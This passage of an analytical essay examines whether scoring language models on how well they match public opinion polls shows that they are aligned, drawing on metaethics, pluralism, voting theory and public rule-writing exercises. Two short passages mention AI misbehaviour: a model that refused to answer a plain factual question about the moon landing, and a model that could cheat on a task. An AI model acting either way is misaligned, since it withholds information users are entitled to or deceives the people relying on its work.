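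Old polls cause a similar problem. Pew asked OpinionQA's questions about guns in 2017. If public opinion on a two-option question has since shifted by eight percentage points, a model that matches today's opinion loses 0.08 from its score on that question.

Asking for consent can bias the sample. Suppose half the public thinks AI does more harm than good, and a pollster asks respondents whether AI researchers may use their answers. If 60% of the critics and 90% of the others agree, critics make up only 40% of the remaining sample. Measured against that sample, a model that matches the public exactly scores 0.90, while one that understates the critics' share as 40% scores 1. Weighting by age or education will not correct this unless those traits explain who refused. The bias may be negligible, as it probably was in the University of Tokyo's study of choices in games, where hardly anyone opted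 out.

Removing people to protect their privacy mostly reduces the reliability of scores for small groups. Deleting 30 people from a file of 1,500 can change an overall percentage by about two points at most. But if all 30 were among the file's 40 Muslims, the score for Muslims would be based on ten people, probably those with the least unusual combinations of traits.

If people consent to testing and publication separately, the pollster can run the test on everyone who agreed to testing, publish the score without releasing the records of those who refused publication, and state how much this score differs from the score on the public file. The pollster has to leave out the answers of people who refused testing, but can still report how many refused.

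### Which repairs work

Shuffling the answer options removes order bias from the average. *GYROval* (2026) describes shuffling as the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text. But if only an even spread of answers remains after shuffling, the answers are no more representative than before.

Liu and colleagues propose mixing a model's stated percentages with its token probabilities. Across six models, the top answer in the mixture matched the one the model would actually give on 95.6% of questions, up from 71.6%. The average distance from human opinion rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. The mixture describes the model more accurately but doesn't change the answers users get.

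Fine-tuning changes a model's answers, with mixed results. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) found that training on human answer distributions also improved answers to new questions in the same domain, but could damage other abilities, such as creative writing. Da Silva and colleagues trained six models on Mexican survey answers. This brought the models' average answers closer to Mexico's but did not improve how well they represented differences among Mexicans. A better overall score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model represents minorities better.

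### What to report beside the score

At a minimum, a paper should state:

- the exact model and prompt, and whether the answers came from token probabilities, repeated sampling or stated percentages
- the score of an even spread and, for group scores, the score from giving every group the overall average
- the range of scores across several option orders and wordings
- the share of replies that refused or did not fit the options, which reached 85% for one small model that Chen and colleagues tested
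- how often free-text answers to a sample of the questions took the same side
- the poll's dates, recruitment method and group sizes, and how many people refused consent or were removed
- whether the questions or results could have been in the training data
- how well the correlations between answers match, if the paper claims to simulate people

Röttger and colleagues also recommend limiting claims to the setting tested. For example, a paper could claim that one version of a model, answering multiple-choice questions in English, came closer to Pew's 2021 respondents than an even spread of answers did.

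## Whether matching public opinion makes a model aligned

Suppose a model passes all of those checks when researchers compare it with American adults. Its developer might then argue:

1. The model's answers match the population's.
2. A model whose answers match the population's is aligned.
3. Therefore the model is aligned.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but better measurement supports only the first. The second, the matching premise, is a claim about how models ought to behave. The DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that studying what people do or believe cannot by itself settle such a claim, because people can be mistaken.

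### Three questions on which matching goes wrong

Whether matching public opinion makes a model aligned may depend on the standard of alignment, so the premise needs testing against users' intentions, public opinion and what is right.

In a 2012 survey for the US National Science Foundation, only about half of adults knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses. A model that matched the public's answers would misinform about half of the people who asked. Someone with flu who asks whether antibiotics kill viruses wants the truth, so the model would fail its user, and misleading a sick person is wrong on almost any moral view. The public would probably object too, since people who hold a false belief don't usually want a chatbot to spread it.

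A defender could limit the matching premise to questions of value. That helps with the antibiotics example, but many poll questions mix facts and values. Ruth's question about how much easy access to guns contributes to gun violence is largely about causes, although people's answers tend to follow their politics.

Moral questions raise a different problem, because the majority view may be unjust. In 1958 a Gallup poll found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. On OpinionQA's formula, a model that always approved would have scored about 0.04 on that question, and one that always disapproved about 0.96. If the majority was unjust, the score ranks the two models the wrong way round. By 2021 approval had reached 94%, so the model that always approved would have gone from badly misaligned to well aligned on this measure without changing.

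Polling only the people an injustice harms would not fully solve this. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to expect little and so ask for less than they are owed.

On some questions a chatbot arguably should not take a side. Suppose 60% of a country thinks abortion should usually be legal and 40% thinks it should not. A model that matched the country would tell three in five users, at random, that it should be legal and tell the rest that it should not. This would not help a user think the question through, and it is unlikely to be what either camp wants from a chatbot. Polls like Pew's mostly record people's opinions about abortion, which are different from their opinions about what a chatbot should say about it.

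### What realists, relativists and constructivists can say

The matching premise might still be true if public opinion had some special connection with what is right. Whether such a connection exists depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true.

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, so for them public opinion is at most evidence of which claims are true. It can be good evidence, as the Condorcet jury theorem shows. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a prejudice reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. The theorem also assumes that people judge independently, and people who grew up with the same schools and churches do not.

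Even if all the theorem's conditions hold, it supports following the majority, not matching the spread of opinion. In the favourable case, a model that matched the spread would be right about 60% of the time, the same as a person picked at random.

Relativists think that moral claims are true only relative to some group's standards, so they have to say which group. Ruth belongs to a country, a state, a religion and a generation, and their standards may differ. OpinionQA's overall score uses American adults as the reference group, but people all over the world use chatbots. A group's standards are also different from the distribution of its members' answers. If 60% of a society condemns eating dogs, a relativist could say that eating dogs is wrong there, or that the society has no settled standard, but could hardly say that it is wrong 60% of the time. Gabriel also rejects a "naive form of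 cultural relativism" on which any society's conception of justice would be acceptable, however oppressive.

Constructivists think the right principles are those people would accept under suitable conditions. In John Rawls's version, people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Poll respondents know both, and pollsters want their answers to reflect both. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe, and might also want human control and priority for the worst off. They would have good reason to reject a rule that models must match majority prejudice, since any of them might turn out to be in an interracial couple in 1958.

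A constructivist can still use polls to learn who objects to a principle. But a poll that only counts answers does not record how reasonable the objections are, which is what matters to a constructivist.

Some philosophers, such as J. L. Mackie, deny that there are any objective moral values. This view doesn't justify matching public opinion, because if nothing is objectively right, it isn't objectively right for models to match the public either. The developer still has to defend the choice on practical grounds.

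Gabriel thinks the metaethical dispute matters less for AI than it seems, because developers can only align a model with somebody's beliefs about value. That is true, but it leaves open whose beliefs they should use and how.

### The best reasons for following the public

The argument from legitimacy is that if the public has no say in how a chatbot behaves, a company's staff will decide, and they have no obvious right to do so. Gabriel notes that voting treats people as equals and lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed. It can also make a principle binding in a way that good arguments alone cannot.

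This is a strong reason to let the public help write the rules for chatbots. It is a poor reason for matching public opinion, because democracies use votes to reach a decision. A party that wins 60% of the vote governs for the whole term, rather than for 60% of it.

Another defence of matching public opinion is humility. Gabriel, following Rawls, argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not prove it to everyone, because reasonable people disagree about how to live. Building that theory into powerful AI would impose it on people who reject it. A developer should therefore be wary of making a chatbot argue for one view of abortion. But humility is a better reason to have the chatbot explain the disagreement than to have it pick an opinion at random, and it doesn't apply to factual questions such as how antibiotics work.

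The most developed defence comes from work on pluralism, the idea that AI should serve people with different values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
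- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is.

An Overton-pluralistic model would answer Ruth's question about guns by setting out the main views and the evidence for each. A steerable model could, at a user's request, answer as a rural widow might. A distributionally pluralistic model would answer "not too much" 22% of the time if 22% of the public gave that answer. Ziems and colleagues list OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as tests of distributional pluralism.

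Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations and trying out survey questions, where the purpose is to copy the spread of opinion. They also note that such a model repeats harmful views as often as people hold them, and that somebody has to choose which population it should match, with no obvious choice for a general chatbot like ChatGPT.

One suggestion is that developers might reduce the harm by first excluding unreasonable answers. But then whether the model's views are morally acceptable depends mostly on the judgement about what is reasonable. In 1958, a filter that excluded opposition to mixed marriages would have removed about 96% of the public's answers, and the model's score for matching public opinion would have fallen sharply.

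Overton pluralism also depends on someone's judgement of what is reasonable. If that judgement is poor, the model may give a fringe theory the same space as well-supported science. Steerable models can reduce groups to stereotypes, and developers have to decide which perspectives to refuse. Even so, Overton pluralism is the best default of the three when an ordinary user asks about a contested question. It would probably lower a representativeness score, since a reply that fairly presents three views doesn't choose any of the poll's options. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports training a single small model to answer this way, whereas an earlier method needed several models and another to summarise their output.

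### Preferences as evidence, and norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to a broader assumption behind the matching premise, that aligning AI means satisfying people's preferences. It argues that the preferences researchers collect are only information about what matters, and that the best way to use it depends on the aim.

Suppose researchers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Counting the answers equally is sensible for finding out what users would enjoy, but it is a bad way to decide whether the model should reproduce the stories, because it gives no special weight to the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

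Matching the majority's view can also cause problems when annotators judge whether text is harmful. If most of them don't notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on the majority's ratings will almost certainly cause harm. Researchers could instead recruit the people most affected by such text, or give extra weight to the strongest objection. Either remedy would lower a representativeness score, because both deliberately depart from the population's proportions.

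Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. On their account, a good assistant does not assume it knows what a person values, helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, and may refuse to harm others. This account explains the abortion case better than matching public opinion does. People expect a reference librarian to find them good books on both sides, whether or not the librarian's own opinions match the town's.

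People may not agree on the norms either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on a few norms is easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome, and that where negotiation fails, developers could use norms that people *would* agree to. The first reply is convincing, but the second is risky because in practice the developer would probably decide what everybody would have agreed to.

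### How the choice of voting rule changes the result

If people are to choose a chatbot's rules together, someone has to combine their views, and social choice theory studies ways to do this. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment researchers should use it. They expect input from a broader group to make systems fairer, give more accurate feedback on factual questions, and win wider acceptance.

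They also give an example in which 23 people rank three options and three established voting rules each pick a different winner. The options could be, for instance, ways for a chatbot to respond when someone asks about assisted dying.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Give a view | Explain both sides | Decline |
| 4 | Give a view | Decline | Explain both sides |
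| 9 | Explain both sides | Decline | Give a view |
| 4 | Decline | Give a view | Explain both sides |
| 2 | Decline | Explain both sides | Give a view |

Instant runoff removes declining, the option with the fewest first choices. Four of the six people who chose it first prefer giving a view to explaining both sides, so giving a view wins 12 to 11.

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. Declining wins with 25 points, while explaining both sides gets 24 and giving a view gets 20.

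Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer giving a view to explaining both sides (12 to 11), explaining both sides to declining (13 to 10), and declining to giving a view (15 to 8). These majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, and explaining both sides wins.

The result also depends on which options are listed. Giving a view came last under the Borda count, but if nobody had proposed it, the same rule would have chosen explaining both sides over declining by 13 to 10. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, recent work shows that standard RLHF, which pools comparisons from many annotators, is equivalent to a Borda count. Developers who train this way are therefore using a voting rule, whether or not they meant to, and whoever writes the candidate answers can influence which one wins.

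Better mathematics cannot remove the need to choose between rules for combining people's rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, every such rule violates at least one of a few conditions that each seem reasonable. One condition is that no single person dictates the result. Another is that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, which the Borda count violated in the example above.

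A model that matches a population in effect picks a survey respondent at random for each question, with chances set by the survey weights, and gives that person's answer instead of holding a vote. Economists call such rules random dictatorships. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies these rules and shows that, under simplifying assumptions about people's preferences, ordinary RLHF has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as sampling an annotator for each question and following that person's choice.

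Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences in such a lottery, but it ignores how much people care. Suppose 90 people would each gain 1 point of welfare from one answer, while 10 people would each gain 20 from the other. Always giving the second answer produces 200 points. The lottery gives the first answer 90% of the time and produces an average of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 200 = 101 points.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested several rules on the choices of 2,387 annotators in Meta's Community Alignment dataset. Under RLHF, the lottery and a rule that maximised total welfare, some annotators did worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random.

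The researchers then set a minimum welfare level *b* for everyone. If *U*ₙ is person *n*'s welfare and *w*ₙ is that person's weight, the task is to maximise Σ *w*ₙ*U*ₙ while keeping every *U*ₙ at or above *b*. The solution is the same as maximising

Σ (*w*ₙ + *η*ₙ)*U*ₙ,

where *η*ₙ is extra weight that is zero for everyone above the minimum. This protects the people who would otherwise lose most, but lowers average welfare, and by more as the minimum rises.

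Developers who leave everything to the data still set weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that RLHF already does this through who joins the annotator pool. They call the question of who should set the weights one of governance and leave it open.

### What people say when asked for rules

Two AI companies have asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The two organisations recruited 1,002 US adults, told them that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and invited them to propose rules and vote on one another's. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, leaving 275.

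The researchers sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. They then wrote the model's constitution, or list of rules, from the statements that scored at least 0.723. Since neither share can exceed 1, a statement needed the agreement of at least 72.3% of each group. For example, a statement backed by 95% of a group of 700 and 40% of a group of 300 would have 78.5% support overall but would be left out because it scored only 0.38.

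*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. That criticism is too simple, because the scoring prevented a large group from outvoting a smaller one. But the scoring protected only groups identified from voting patterns. If blind people made up 2% of each group, for instance, their unanimous objection would barely affect the score.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one written by Anthropic. The models did equally well on language and maths, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. But its OpinionQA scores were two to three points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think the scores were lower because the public's model declined to give opinions more often, in line with the public's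 rules on impartiality.

The most direct evidence against the premise that matching public opinion makes a model aligned is that when Americans wrote rules for a chatbot, the resulting model matched Americans' opinions less than the model it was compared with. The difference is small, it comes from one pair of models that are now several generations old, and the explanation is the researchers' best guess. Still, anyone who takes public opinion as the standard of alignment has to choose between the public's answers to polls and its wishes about chatbots, and the wishes are the better standard.

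The public's model was impartial about politics but still stated facts on a controversial question. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

The project was only partly democratic. The researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, although chatbots can affect them too. They also wrote 21 statements to start the process, decided which submissions were relevant, and left the model to handle conflicts between rules.

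OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger international exercise that used examples instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, read prompts on contested subjects and ranked four possible responses to each. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

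That figure does not show that 80% of people endorse the Model Spec. The participants never reviewed the document, and they all had to read English. OpenAI also warns that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules, so part of the agreement may come from that training.

Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes proposed in response and rejected or postponed others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI did not adopt requests for tailored political content or erotica for consenting adults.

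OpenAI's argument for caution about political content was reasonable, because people who judge one response at a time don't see the risk of mass manipulation. But a company that can reject the public's answer is consulting the public while still making the decision itself. OpenAI admits that it did not check its final proposals with the participants and that a process with so many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy.

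Both exercises also depended on how the organisers asked the question. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of written comment. Annotators explaining why they preferred one everyday response to another mostly wrote about directness and helpfulness. PRISM's participants, asked what principles AI should follow in general, wrote much more about safety, fairness and tone. People who rate ordinary chats rarely see a dangerous answer, so their ratings are weak evidence of how much they care about danger.

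A choice also doesn't show why someone made it. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, a user types nonsense words and an annotator prefers the longer of two polite replies, explaining that the shorter one sounded snarky. A researcher who saw only the choice might conclude that the annotator likes detail. When Bell and colleagues built a constitution from people's reasons and general values, participants preferred it to one that a model had inferred from choices alone. For OpenAI's *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues also collected both people's rankings and the values behind them.

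### Whether answering a poll authorises anyone

When Ruth answered "not too much", she was reporting what she believed, not asking for a chatbot to say so to 22% of its users. She might think a chatbot should keep quiet about guns. Her answer is evidence of what people like her think, and a developer who ignores them may be treating them badly, but her answer doesn't give the developer permission to act in her name.

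More consent would not change this. Ruth could agree to let a company train a model on her answers, as someone might let a newspaper print her letter, without making the company her representative. Her consent would remove one objection she could have made to the use of her data, but authority over a model that affects millions of other people would have to come from them as well.

Matching public opinion does not give people the assurances that an election does. An exit poll could not elect anyone, even if it predicted every vote correctly. Unlike poll respondents, voters know that their ballots will decide the result under rules fixed in advance, that the losers can challenge the count, and that everyone can vote again in a few years.

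Huang and colleagues' exercise was closer to a vote than Pew's polls are, because participants knew what their answers were for and the question was about chatbots. To claim real authority, a company would also have to bind itself to the result, include people outside the United States if they use the product, and repeat the exercise. Repetition matters because, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, training on preferences fixes a model to a snapshot while users and the world continue to change.

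OpenAI wrote in 2026 that deciding which values AI should ultimately embody requires "societal deliberation and collective input". A poll can provide some of the input but no deliberation, since respondents answer alone, often within seconds, and never hear one another's reasons.

### What a high score does support

A score for matching public opinion does not measure how a model behaves, since a model can give the public's answer to a question about honesty and still cheat on a task. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on organisations' decisions and found that, in one area, models with similar accuracy differed widely in how well they followed the organisation's values.

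If a model has passed the checks on measurement, a high score is still good evidence that it can stand in for the surveyed population when a pollster tries out new questions of the same kind. If its scores are also similar across groups, that is evidence that it doesn't give the opinions of, say, young graduates to everyone who asks. This would matter to Ruth, though it would not show that the model treats her well.

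Scores can also help a developer notice changes. Suppose a new version's score for people over 65 falls from 0.85 to 0.75 while its scores for other ages stay the same. The developer should read the questions that caused the fall. The new version needs fixing if it has started to dismiss older people's worries about living alone, but it has improved if it has stopped repeating a mistake about antibiotics that is common among people over 65.
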